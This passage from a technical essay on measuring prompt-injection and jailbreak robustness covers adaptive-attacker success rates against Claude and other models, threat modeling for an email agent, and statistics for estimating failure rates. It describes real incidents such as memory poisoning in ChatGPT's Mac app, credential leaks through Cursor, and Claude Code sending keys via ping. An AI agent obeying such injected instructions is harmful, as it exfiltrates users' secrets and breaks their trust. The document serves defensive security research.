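An attacker who can choose the goal may also succeed much more often than the average across scenarios. In a larger follow-up with 60 runs per target, attackers got Opus to reveal a previous user's password in 50% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for Gemini. When attackers instead forged an instruction to accept a scientific paper, Gemini complied in 43% of runs, GPT-5.4 in one run and Opus in none.

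Newer models show a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tried 7,826 harmful requests on several Claude models. Fixed disguises, such as ciphers and standard role-play templates, worked in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5. A search that revised its prompts based on the model's replies succeeded on 8.5% of the requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

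An attacker can also have advantages other than feedback. Franco had an attacking model reword each request persuasively, with one try and no feedback. This worked on only 0.4% of requests to Fable 5, but on 7.6% of requests to its successor, Fable 5.1, where the search succeeded on 8.8%. Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, so the results compare pairs of targets and attackers, and may overstate how much weaker Fable 5.1 is.

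### The same scenarios with a better attacker

Gray Swan's two coding tests for Anthropic used the same 40 scenarios and the same number of attempts but different versions of the automated attacker. The newer version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with step-by-step reasoning turned on and no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

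| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% |

Opus 5 looked more than three times as robust as either Fable model against the older attacker, but it did worst of the four models against the newer one. With 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, the older attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 27 of them, or 67.5%. The newer attacker's average success rate on a single attempt was higher than that.

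These figures include answers from the older fallback model, Opus 4.8, which handled 99% of Fable 5's requests in the test with the older attacker. With the newer attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests, and all the successful attacks came through those rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But the newer attacker succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the fallback model does not explain the whole increase.

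The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* had earlier reported that attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That result and the 90.93% can both be correct, since the tasks and the attacks were different. But a company could not use the browser result to predict how Opus 5 would do in coding against an attacker trained for it.

### Are these attackers realistic?

Anthropic believes the newer attacker reflects "a highly permissive threat model rather than expected real-world threat models", but still considers testing against it a useful stress test. Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test and gave it 200 tries at each. Anthropic argues that real attackers usually have neither advantage, because they don't know the details of the system they are attacking and because repeated attempts make detection more likely.

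Other tests give attackers feedback that they might not get in practice. Contestants in the study by Nasr and colleagues could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. Jain and colleagues told the attacking model how each attempt had scored. Someone who hides instructions in an email to a stranger may learn nothing when the attack fails.

The traditional reply is Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 argument that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs tend to leak, and a key is much easier to replace than a design. Nasr and colleagues make the same assumption about language model defenses, and also give the attacker plenty of computing power. They want to measure the strength of the defense rather than the limits of a particular attacker, and they would not call a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors could break it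 in a day. Keeping the design of one defense, MELON, secret only lowered the attacker's success rate from 95% to 76%.

Kerckhoffs's principle is only a partial answer to Anthropic's objection, because it concerns what an attacker knows, and a limit on attempts can work even if everyone knows about it. A bank can announce that it locks an account after several wrong passcodes without weakening the lock. The details of a particular deployment, such as which files a coding agent will read, are a harder case. Outsiders may not know them, but nobody chose them at random, as one would a key, so an attacker may be able to guess enough of them.

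Attackers can also practice on other models first. Gray Swan trained its older attacker against earlier Claude models, then ran it unchanged against the newer ones. In a separate browser test, Anthropic used attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7. Without added safeguards, these attacks worked in 2.1% of attempts on Opus 5 and 6.0% on Fable 5. An attacker who has practiced this way may need only a few attempts on the target, which gives the defender less to detect.

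Many attacks do not transfer well from one model to another. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful sequences of attempts, which worked again in 67.2% of trials on the original target but in only 11.8% on other models. Attacks that had worked on GPT-5.4 succeeded against Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had worked on Gemini succeeded against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. An attacker therefore gains most by practicing on the same model as the target, which is often possible because many companies build their products on models that anyone can pay to use. A rehearsed attack may still fail because of the company's own instructions, tools or filters.

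Finding an attack also takes less effort than it used to. GCG, a gradient-based attack from 2023, used 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to produce one short string. In the AgentDojo tests by Nasr and colleagues, search typically needed 13 to 110 queries to find its first success, depending on the model and defense. The comparison is rough because the goals differed and the second figure leaves out cases where search never succeeded. Franco ran the attacking models on local hardware with no human expert involved, and about half of the search's apparent successes against Fable 5 came at the first step. The assumption that attackers will remain weak may therefore prove wrong even if the defense never changes.

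### How to use each kind of figure

Static tests are easy to run and repeat. A developer can run the same attacks on every new version of a model to see whether an old weakness has come back. The results also give some idea of the risk from people who copy published attacks unchanged. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke every filter they tried, think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A high failure rate on static tests is a clear warning, but a low rate is only weak evidence that a defense will stop an attacker who adapts.

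Adaptive tests are more useful for deciding what a model should be able to do. If an agent can send money and a skilled attacker would profit from misusing it, the designer should plan for the attack to succeed. But an adaptive rate doesn't predict how often real attacks will work, so the 90.93% figure does not mean that nine in ten real prompt injections will get past Opus 5. Adding the safeguards specific to prompt injection reduced the rate to 18.21% in the same test. A forecast would also require estimates of how many attackers of each skill level will try, what they know about the deployment and how many attempts they can make before someone stops them.

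The failure rate measured against an adaptive attacker may also be far below the worst case. The earlier figure of 2.68% for Opus 5 was too low as an upper limit by a factor of 34, even though it also came from an attacker that had trained on the test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each.

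## What a threat model must state when a defense can fail

A threat model states what a system has to protect, who might attack it, how they might get in and which defenses are meant to stop them. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, a guide from a software security nonprofit, says the aim is to "identify, communicate, and understand threats and mitigations". In OWASP's *CRV2 AppThreatModeling*, a team lists the application's entry points, the assets an attacker would want and the access rights outsiders get, then ranks the threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older six-stage guide, starts with the assets, then maps the system's parts, trust boundaries and data flows. The team typically records a mitigation for each threat and whether it is in place.

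That last column suits a signature check, which is either present or missing, but it is much less informative about a safeguard that works most of the time. In more recent guidance on AI systems, Microsoft drops the older assumption that a team can remove a risk completely, and treats residual risk (what remains after all safeguards) as normal. Microsoft also warns against ranking threats by impact times likelihood, because a failure that occurs once in a million interactions can occur thousands of times a day in a global product. It recommends using severity to decide which threats to address first and likelihood to choose the response, with automatic controls for frequent failures and human review for rare, severe ones.

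A team can't plan its response to a defense's failures from the failure rate alone. The same rate may be harmless or ruinous depending on how often an attacker can try, what the attacker learns from each try, and how much damage a successful attack does.

### A mail agent with every entry filled in

Suppose a company with 10,000 customers sells an agent that reads a user's mail, answers questions about it and can send mail in the user's name. The assets are the contents of each mailbox, the user's reputation as a sender, and every other account whose password can be reset by email. The entry point is any incoming message. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who knows only the victim's address, and the company makes the same assumption. Its mitigations are a model trained to ignore instructions in mail and a filter that screens incoming messages.

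An ordinary threat model could end there, with both mitigations marked as present. The table adds the entries needed when mitigations have a failure rate. Its figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Entry | Mail agent | What the designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Attack budget | Thousands of emails at almost no cost, each with a 1% chance of success | How many messages from strangers the agent reads in a day |
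| Feedback | Stolen mail arrives after a success; a failure brings only silence | Automatic replies and read receipts, which tell a sender more |
| Exposed targets | 10,000 mailboxes behind the same model and filter | The pace of the rollout, and which customers get the power to send |
| Detection | The filter flags 10% of failed attacks; a block may follow at once or a day later | The filter, the logs and the delay before a block |
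| New identity | Another sending address, nearly free | Whether mail from strangers reaches the agent at all |
| Loss | Nobody can recall a sent message, and one reset code can cost an account | A delay before sending, a cap on messages, and which mail the agent may open |

The designer cannot control the price of an email address or the skill of the models that write attacks, and has to enter both in the threat model as they are.

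An attack budget means little unless it is compared with the effort a successful attack takes. Wu and colleagues hijacked all 63 working mail applications they attacked, with fewer than two attempts on average before the first success, so a budget of thousands is far more than such an attacker needs. Other defenses take more attempts to defeat. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a contest in which 839 people tried 461,640 times to make a simulated mail assistant send an unauthorized message. Attackers had to make five to six times as many attempts against a language model prompted to spot injections as against text classifiers.

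A team can also state the attacker's budget in dollars. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker would expect to spend to find a universal jailbreak, one method that unlocks most forbidden requests in a given field. Confirming that a method works reliably can account for much of that cost, so the modeled attacker screens each candidate on eight requests before paying for a full test. A dollar figure is useful because the team can compare it with what the attacker stands to gain. The figure also depends on the defender. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which is about attackers who copy a model by training another on its answers, notes that an attacker's supply of queries depends on money, the provider's quotas and enforcement, and the attacker's skill at getting around them.

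It is hard to deny an attacker feedback. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) built *AutoDojo*, a test in which a language model revises a hidden instruction over a few rounds and learns only how many users' agents carried it out. The mail agent's attacker gets roughly the same information, since stolen messages either arrive or don't. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, the PIGuard filter had stopped every attack in a fixed collection, but 28.0% of the revised attacks succeeded.

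*Trident* (2026), an agent design that uses three language models, measures feedback by counting the bits of information that flow back to the attacker in each run. It also counts the bits of influence that untrusted content has on the agent. A run that exceeds its limit fails. Replaying recorded runs with GPT-4.1 suggests that a cap of 32 bits on each would lower one measure of attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%, but would also lower the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 54.2% to 49.0%, a large loss of usefulness for a small gain in security.

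A threat model must state how many targets are exposed. If an agent reads mail for 10,000 customers who each receive 50 messages a day, it reads half a million messages a day. A mistake it makes once in a million messages would then happen about every other day. Because the mailboxes share a model and a filter, they are also likely to fail together.

The loss entry needs both a number and a size, and a limit on the number may do nothing about the size. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through an agent that may send one message per run. The agent reads its user's calendar and a password reset code, and then an outsider's email, which asks for a meeting and also for the code. If it obeys the injected request first, the code goes out, and the software then denies the legitimate reply because the allowance is gone. In a second version the agent sends the calendar before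 it opens the outsider's email. The paper proves that the same limit now blocks every injected message, whatever the model does. The designer gets this protection by changing the order of two steps, although an agent often has to read a message before it can answer it. (A later section covers designs that limit damage in this way.)

### The race between success and detection

The earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, applies only if the attacker can keep going no matter how many attempts the defender notices. Suppose instead that the company blocks the sender as soon as it detects a failed attempt.

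Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that the company detects it, independently of whether it succeeds. With probability *p* the attacker wins, even if an alarm goes off at the same moment. With probability (1 − *p*)*d* the attempt fails and the company blocks the attacker. With probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) it fails unnoticed, and the attacker is back at the start with the same chance of winning as before. Calling that chance *W* gives

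*W* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*W*

and solving for *W* gives

*W* = *p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*)

With *p* at 1% and *d* at 10%, *W* is 0.01/0.109, or about 9%. The filter misses nine attacks in ten but still cuts the attacker's chances from 63% to 9%, because a persistent attacker has to get past it repeatedly. When *p* and *d* are both small, the attacker's odds are close to *p*/*d*, so doubling *d* helps about as much as halving *p*.

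The formula assumes that detection has consequences for the attacker. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, about 29,000 distinct messages made the assistant call its email tool, and only about 3,000 of them also got past the defenses. But contestants lost nothing when a defense caught them, so they could keep trying.

It also assumes that the block is immediate. If staff review flagged mail a day later and the attacker sends 50 more emails in the meantime, the attacker's chance of success rises from 9% to 45%. A limit of five emails a day reduces those extra emails to five and the chance of success to about 14%. Without the review, the same limit would only delay the attacker, who would need 20 days to complete 100 attempts.

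*Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes a similar race in payment fraud, where fraudsters have to extract their money before the platform freezes their accounts and therefore pack their transactions into short bursts. A threat model should thus give the speed of detection in the same units as the speed of the attack. An attacker with a script may need only minutes, so a review within a day could come too late.

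Holding outgoing mail until the check finishes is better still, because a detected attempt then fails even if it fooled the agent. The attacker's chance of success becomes *p*(1 − *d*)/(*p* + *d* − *pd*). The delay lowers that chance only from 9.2% to 8.3% if the check detects 10% of attempts, but tenfold, from 1.1% to 0.11%, if it detects 90%. It therefore helps most when a company already has a good detector.

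### What a new identity costs

A block stops an attacker only until the attacker returns under another name. With ten fresh accounts, the chance that at least one wins the race is

1 − (1 − 0.092)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 62%

which is almost exactly what 100 undetected attempts would give. An account lasts ten attempts on average before the company detects one, so ten accounts buy about 100 attempts. Detection has turned a limit on attempts into a price per attempt, and whether the price deters anyone depends on what an account costs.

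New accounts can cost an attacker very little, even when a service verifies them by phone. *Identity Amortization* (2026) gives the example of an attacker who wants 60 accounts, buys 12 SIM cards at 42 cents each, and registers five accounts on each card, for about nine cents per account. An honest user who buys one verification code pays nearly 15 cents. Limiting each phone number to three accounts raises the attacker's total bill from $5.38 to $8.74 and costs most honest users nothing, though it inconveniences people with good reason to keep several accounts on one number. A fee on every account that achieved somewhat less would more than double what the honest user pays.

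Even with the limit, ten accounts cost about $1.46. An attacker with a 9% chance per account needs 11 accounts on average for one success, which costs less than $2 at 15 cents each. If accounts cost $50 each, perhaps because the company checks identity documents, the total is about $545. Whether that is enough to deter the attacker depends on how much the contents of the mailbox are worth to them.

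*Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) recommends making disposable identities harder to obtain, for instance through stronger identity or payment checks, to make defenses that track users over time more useful. It adds that switching between accounts can look unusual and give the attacker away.

The mail agent is harder to defend because its attackers aren't customers. The company can block only a sending address, and a new one is nearly free. It could instead let the agent read mail only from people the user has written to before, so that an attacker would have to take over a friend's or colleague's account. In *ClawSafety* (2026), an agent seemed to apply such a rule on its own. It rejected every request from an unknown address, while requests for data that appeared to come from a team lead or direct manager succeeded most often. But the attackers in the tests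 by Wu and colleagues were also strangers, and they hijacked every application. The company therefore shouldn't rely on the model to reject strangers' requests, and should enforce the rule with ordinary software. The rule would make the agent less useful to anyone who gets mail from new clients, and each message from an attacker who does take over a colleague's account may be much more likely to succeed.

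### When there is nothing to detect

All of this depends on the defender being able to see the attacker's failed attempts. An attacker can practice on a downloaded copy of the model, then send the victim only the email that worked. The detection rate during practice is zero, and the company can't raise it by improving its filter or logs. Practice on a rented model is nearly as hidden from the mail company, although the firm that rents out the model may notice. If the attacker must practice on the company's own product, the company can watch for it, and the cost of a new customer account matters again.

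To measure how much practice helps an attacker, Wu and colleagues had two automated methods repeatedly rewrite an attack against a fixed test setup, then sent the finished emails to other agents with no further feedback. The emails worked in 26% and 33% of trials. An attack they designed specifically for mail agents worked in 353 of 480 trials (74%), while four standard templates worked in 5% to 8%. Four popular spam and phishing classifiers flagged only 5% to 9% of the specialized emails.

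With *p* at 33% and *d* at 10%, the attacker succeeds before being detected 83% of the time. Raising detection to 50% only lowers this to about half, because a third of attackers succeed with their first email. A threat model should therefore give separate success rates for an attacker who has to learn on the live system and one who arrives prepared. Detection and bans protect mainly against the first. To protect against the second, the designer has to reduce the attack's success rate or the loss it causes.

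### Putting legitimate users in the model

The race formula includes only the attacker and the defender, so in it more detection is always better. A real filter also flags legitimate users. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) includes these users in a threat model called D-SEC (Dynamic Security Utility Threat Model). D-SEC has a developer, attackers and legitimate users, and it models the behavior of attackers and users separately. Both interact with the application in sessions of prompts and replies, where each reply can influence the next prompt.

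D-SEC measures a defense in two ways:

- The attacker failure rate (AFR) is the share of attackers' sessions that end without a successful attack.
- The session completion rate (SCR) is the share of users' sessions that the defense never blocks.

The developer then chooses the defense that maximizes

(1 − λ) × AFR + λ × SCR

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the developer gives to users. A defense that blocks everything has a perfect AFR and an SCR of zero. Because the AFR counts attackers rather than prompts, it already includes persistence. In the race above it would be 1 − *W*, or 91%.

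The data came from Gandalf, an online game run by the security company Lakera in which players try to get a model to reveal a password. In October and November 2024, Pfister and colleagues ran a version that randomly assigned each player one of three models and one of three tasks, and shuffled the order of some defenses. They collected 279,675 prompts in 36,286 sessions from 15,448 players. With GPT-4 as an open-ended chatbot and all the defenses combined, 78% of attackers failed, and those who succeeded needed 87 prompts on average. These figures are rough because few players got that far.

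Adaptive blocking ends a session after the defense has flagged a set number of prompts. Pfister and colleagues took sessions that players had won with a final prompt that none of the defenses caught, and checked how often the defenses would have flagged the earlier prompts. Ending the session after three flags would have stopped 75% of these attacks. A defense can therefore stop an attack it cannot detect if it catches enough of the failed attempts that precede it.

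How often the defense wrongly blocks users depends heavily on what they ask. With GPT-4, the combined defense wrongly blocked 1.9% of ordinary requests but 26.3% of a small set written to be borderline, such as questions about ciphers and password safety. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 11.0% and 42.0%. If each prompt in a session has the same independent chance of a false alarm, as Pfister and colleagues assume, a limit of three flags would cut off about one in 1,300 ten-prompt sessions of ordinary GPT-4 requests and 51% of borderline ones. Customers of an IT help desk often ask about passwords, so their requests may be closer to the borderline set.

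A defense can make a model less useful without blocking sessions. A long defensive system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) shortened GPT-4's median reply by about 15% compared with no defense. The SCR doesn't measure this effect because a shorter reply isn't a refusal.

There are reasons to expect less than 75% in practice. The three-flag limit did not exist when the players played. Attackers who knew about it would take more care with each prompt, practice elsewhere or start a new session, and D-SEC does not account for the effort or expense of starting one. It also treats every successful attack as equally serious. Assuming that false alarms are independent may also hide a problem for users, since someone who works on one sensitive subject is likely to trip the filter repeatedly.

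Ending the mail agent's session would be a mistake because the session belongs to the victim. An attacker could disable anyone's agent by sending three obviously hostile emails. The company has to either count flags by sender or respond to them by suspending the agent's ability to send email while still letting it read.

### Entries that real incidents point to

Christodorescu and colleagues collected 11 attacks on working agents and classified each by the security principle it violated. Several of the attacks show what happens when a threat model leaves one of the entries above blank.

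In an attack called SpAIware, an untrusted document or website planted instructions in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app. From then on, the app sent all of the user's conversations to the attacker's server. The attacker needed only one success, and the loss grew with every conversation until somebody noticed. A threat model must therefore state the time to detection after a success and a way to undo whatever the attacker has stored, as well as the chance of a successful injection. OpenAI's fix makes such leaks harder by checking the web addresses ChatGPT connects to. But Christodorescu and colleagues point out that deciding which addresses to trust often requires another fallible classifier.

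The code editor Cursor leaked secrets, including cloud credentials, after reading a malicious ticket in the project tracker Jira. Its built-in safeguards resisted some versions of the attack, but simple changes in wording got past them. A threat model should have stated the attack budget, because each rewording takes an attacker almost no effort. The attack also worked only if the developer had turned off human approval for Jira or for nearly everything. Cursor offered that setting as a convenience, so the threat model should also have listed approval as a safeguard that some users will turn off.

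Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains. By mistake, it let ping, a tool for testing network connections, run without approval, and instructions hidden in a code file got the agent to use ping to send out secret keys. This was an ordinary threat-modeling error. The agent's designers had marked the mitigation as present although it covered only some of the ways data could leave. A better estimate of how often the model obeys hidden instructions would not have revealed that ping was unprotected.

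## Estimating a failure rate from red-team results

The previous section assumed that the mail agent failed on 1% of hostile emails. A real company has to estimate its failure rate, usually by having a red team (people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf) make many attempts and counting the successes. Those attempts are a sample, so the true rate could be well above or below the measured one.

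### From a count to an interval

Suppose that *n* independent attempts each succeed with the same probability *p*. The chance of exactly *x* successes follows the binomial distribution:

P(*x*) = [*n*! / (*x*! (*n* − *x*)!)] × *p*<sup>*x*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *x*</sup>

A 95% confidence interval gives the values of *p* that are reasonably compatible with the count. Its upper end is the rate at which a count of *x* or lower has a 2.5% chance of occurring, and its lower end is the rate at which a count of *x* or higher has the same chance. Over many tests, at least 95% of such intervals contain the true rate.

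A common shortcut for a 95% confidence interval is to take the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. This fails when few attacks succeed. If none succeed, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to exactly 0%, so a defense that stopped all five attempts in a test would look perfect.

The case of no successes has a simple answer of its own. If the true rate is *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

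*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a success, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million. With one success, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and with two, to about 6.3/*n*.

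An earlier section treated Claude Fable 5.1's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark, five breaks in 7,124 runs, as exact, but the interval around it runs from 0.02% to 0.16%. The worst-case chance that at least one of 100 attempts works, calculated there as 7%, could therefore be anywhere from 2% to 15%. Even this range assumes the runs were independent, although they came from only 37 scenarios.

### Attempts or scenarios

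Other results for Fable 5.1 show how much the estimate depends on what counts as a trial. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan's automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, and two of the 2,800 attempts succeeded. In a separate test, Anthropic made ten attempts in each of 110 browser scenarios, with and without auto mode, a setting that adds a detector for injected text and a check on risky actions. The table gives 95% intervals counted by attempt and by scenario. For the row with no successes, it gives the rule-of-three upper bound.

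| Test of Fable 5.1 | Successful attempts | Interval | Scenarios broken | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use | 2 of 2,800 (0.07%) | 0.01% to 0.26% | 2 of 14 (14%) | 2% to 43% |
| Browser, no safeguards | 29 of 1,100 (2.6%) | 1.8% to 3.8% | 10 of 110 (9%) | 4% to 16% |
| Browser, auto mode | 0 of 1,100 | below 0.27% | 0 of 110 | below 2.7% |

In the computer-use results, 0.07% is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and 14% is an estimate of how often an attacker with 200 attempts would succeed on a new task of the same kind. The second estimate is imprecise because it comes from only fourteen tasks, and making 2,000 attempts at each task instead of 200 would not make it much more precise.

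The bound of 0.27% for the browser test with auto mode treats the ten attempts at each scenario as independent. If a scenario either always breaks or never does, nine of the ten attempts add no information, and the average rate per attempt could be as high as 2.7%. The correct bound is probably between the two. Without safeguards, the 29 successes fell in only ten scenarios, whereas 29 successes scattered at random over the 1,100 attempts would have hit about 26, which suggests considerable clustering.

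Survey statisticians measure this effect with the formula 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of an estimated rate, where *m* is the number of attempts per scenario and ρ is the correlation between attempts in the same scenario. Claude Opus 5's five successes in the computer-use test all came from one scenario. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 0.08 percentage points, but calculating it from the variation between the 14 scenarios gives 0.18. The variance is therefore about five times as large, which corresponds to a ρ of only 0.02, and the 2,800 attempts give about as much information as 560 independent ones. With the same correlation, ten attempts at each of 280 scenarios would have given as much information as about 2,370 independent attempts. That design would estimate the average rate far better, but it could not show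 what an attacker achieves with 200 attempts at one scenario.

Small counts also make it hard to rank models. Opus 5 had five successes in this test and Fable 5.1 had two. Anthropic rightly considers that difference indistinguishable from noise. If the models were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, seven successes would split at least this unevenly about 45% of the time.

All of these intervals account only for sampling error, and they assume that testers drew the scenarios and attacks at random from those the system will face. That assumption does not hold, because Anthropic curated the browser scenarios and its testers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The 2.7% bound therefore applies only to similar tasks under similar attacks, and a stronger attacker could easily succeed more often.

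### Errors in judging success

Estimating a failure rate also depends on recognizing when an attack has succeeded. This can be straightforward for prompt injection. In the browser test, a program checked whether the injected action had taken place. For jailbreaks, a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether an answer is really harmful.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for the effect of the judge's mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (true positive rate) the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

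TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When real successes are rare, the judge's false positives can far outnumber them. Suppose an attack truly works 0.1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of successes but also counts 1% of failures as successes. The measured rate will be about 1.1%, and 92% of the recorded successes will be false. Running more attempts will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error.

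A tester who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for α, but the result is sensitive to errors in those rates. Someone who hand-checked 500 failures and found that the judge had counted five as successes would know only that the FPR is between 0.3% and 2.3%. Subtracting a number that uncertain from 1.1% could give a small positive rate or a negative one. When successes are rare, it is better to have people check every success the judge reports, which is practical when there are few. They should also check a sample of the reported failures, since the judge may have missed some successes.

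The judge can also make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that attackers break half the time and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates are 46% and 60% if the judge flags 76% of harmful answers and 16% of safe ones from the first model, but 90% and 30% from the second. They cite a real case in which two judges often labeled a safe response typical of Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models.

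A measured success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests. One attack translated each request into a less common language such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was 96.0% under keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. It was 2.7% when a language model scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one target model, 31 of the 50 answers just translated the request back into English.

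Nguyen and colleagues also sent each request to Llama 2, an older Meta model, 100 times with no attack. Keyword matching found at least one success for every request, while the scoring model found one for 50% of requests. An informal check by hand gave about 42%, and a fine-tuned classifier gave 80%. But the classifier was not consistently more lenient than the scoring model. It found no successes for DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in nested fiction, where the scoring model found 37.3%. The judges' criteria for success apparently differed, so no single correction would make their results agree. The test was small and Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat it, but sampling error cannot explain a gap between 96.0% and 2.7%.

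A judge may give different verdicts on the same response, because it is usually a language model with some randomness in its output. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) counted a jailbreak as successful only if the judge gave ten harmful verdicts in a row. Across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge, this lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. The extra verdicts made no difference when the judge's randomness was turned off, but when it was turned up, the rate for one attack under the ten-verdict rule was 32% instead of 86%.

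Published rates may be inflated, as Monteuuis and colleagues conclude, but the ten-verdict rule can underestimate the rate. A judge that recognizes a harmful answer 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row only 60% of the time. An attacker who wants information also needs just one harmful answer. A majority vote would reduce the noise with a less strict standard. Turning off the judge's randomness makes its verdicts consistent but not necessarily correct.

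Human reviewers also have to decide what counts as a success. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce attacks on known software flaws, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and found that one was a repair its policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into requests that were each permitted. Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, and in all four a weaker model supplied the critical steps. The number of successes is therefore 11 by the testers' judgment, ten if misuse of permitted answers counts, four if only working attacks count, and zero if Fable 5.1 must produce the working attack alone. Anthropic reports zero, and expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided. A company worried about attackers who combine several models might prefer to count four.

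### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say success rates can be compared only if they estimate quantities worth comparing and the measurements are valid. Their leading example is a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another, the gradient-based attack GCG, scored 31%. For the higher score, a request counted as broken if any of 392 answers was harmful, while GCG got one answer per request. An attack that works 1% of the time would score 98% under the more generous rule.

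A fair test should therefore give the attack and a plain request the same number of tries. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its randomness set very high, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in an earlier study scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that method's apparent power may have come from repetition.

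The requests can also be a poor match for the claim. One of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in that earlier study asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests in the study's political category against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. The study had reported success rates above 80% in that category, but those rates are weak evidence of whether the models were unsafe.

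### The same attack thousands of times

Red teams often report how many working attacks they found, but this number can be misleading if most of the attacks are copies of one another. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, that train a model to write prompt injections. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 68.75% of 560 practice tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen3-4B on each collection and attacked both copies with three methods that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The strongest method had a 47.5% success rate against it, compared with 27.5% against the other copy.

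Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* that this is 19 hijacked tasks out of 40 against 11 out of 40. A gap of that size would appear by chance roughly one time in ten. The larger collection also gave the weaker defense in two of the other three comparisons, but the gap in each of those three was only one or two tasks. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a larger collection does harm, and better evidence that two-thirds more attacks brought no clear benefit.

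To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped the descriptions into recurring strategies, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished. They scored, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a separate set of attacks. RL-Hammer's score leveled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after about 50 of 250 training steps. A version that earned extra reward for working attacks with unfamiliar strategies reached about 0.60. Both older tools already rewarded variety, but measured it by differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

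Near-copies of an attack distort a success rate in the same way as repeated attempts in one scenario. Seven thousand rewordings of a few tricks are closer to a sample of a few than to a sample of 7,000. If one trick accounts for 90% of a collection, a developer who blocks it can report a tenfold drop in the success rate while leaving every other route open. Similarly, *AutoPI* (2026) notes that an adaptive test can overstate robustness if it leaves out a technique, however well it adapts the techniques it includes.

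### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species they have missed. If *f*<sub>1</sub> species appear exactly once among *n* observations, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation belongs to an unseen species is about *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n*. This is because an observation's species is absent from all the other observations only if it appeared once, so *f*<sub>1</sub>/*n* is the share of observations that would have been new if each had come last. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) recounts how statisticians used related methods to estimate that Shakespeare knew at least 35,000 words that do not appear in his known writings.

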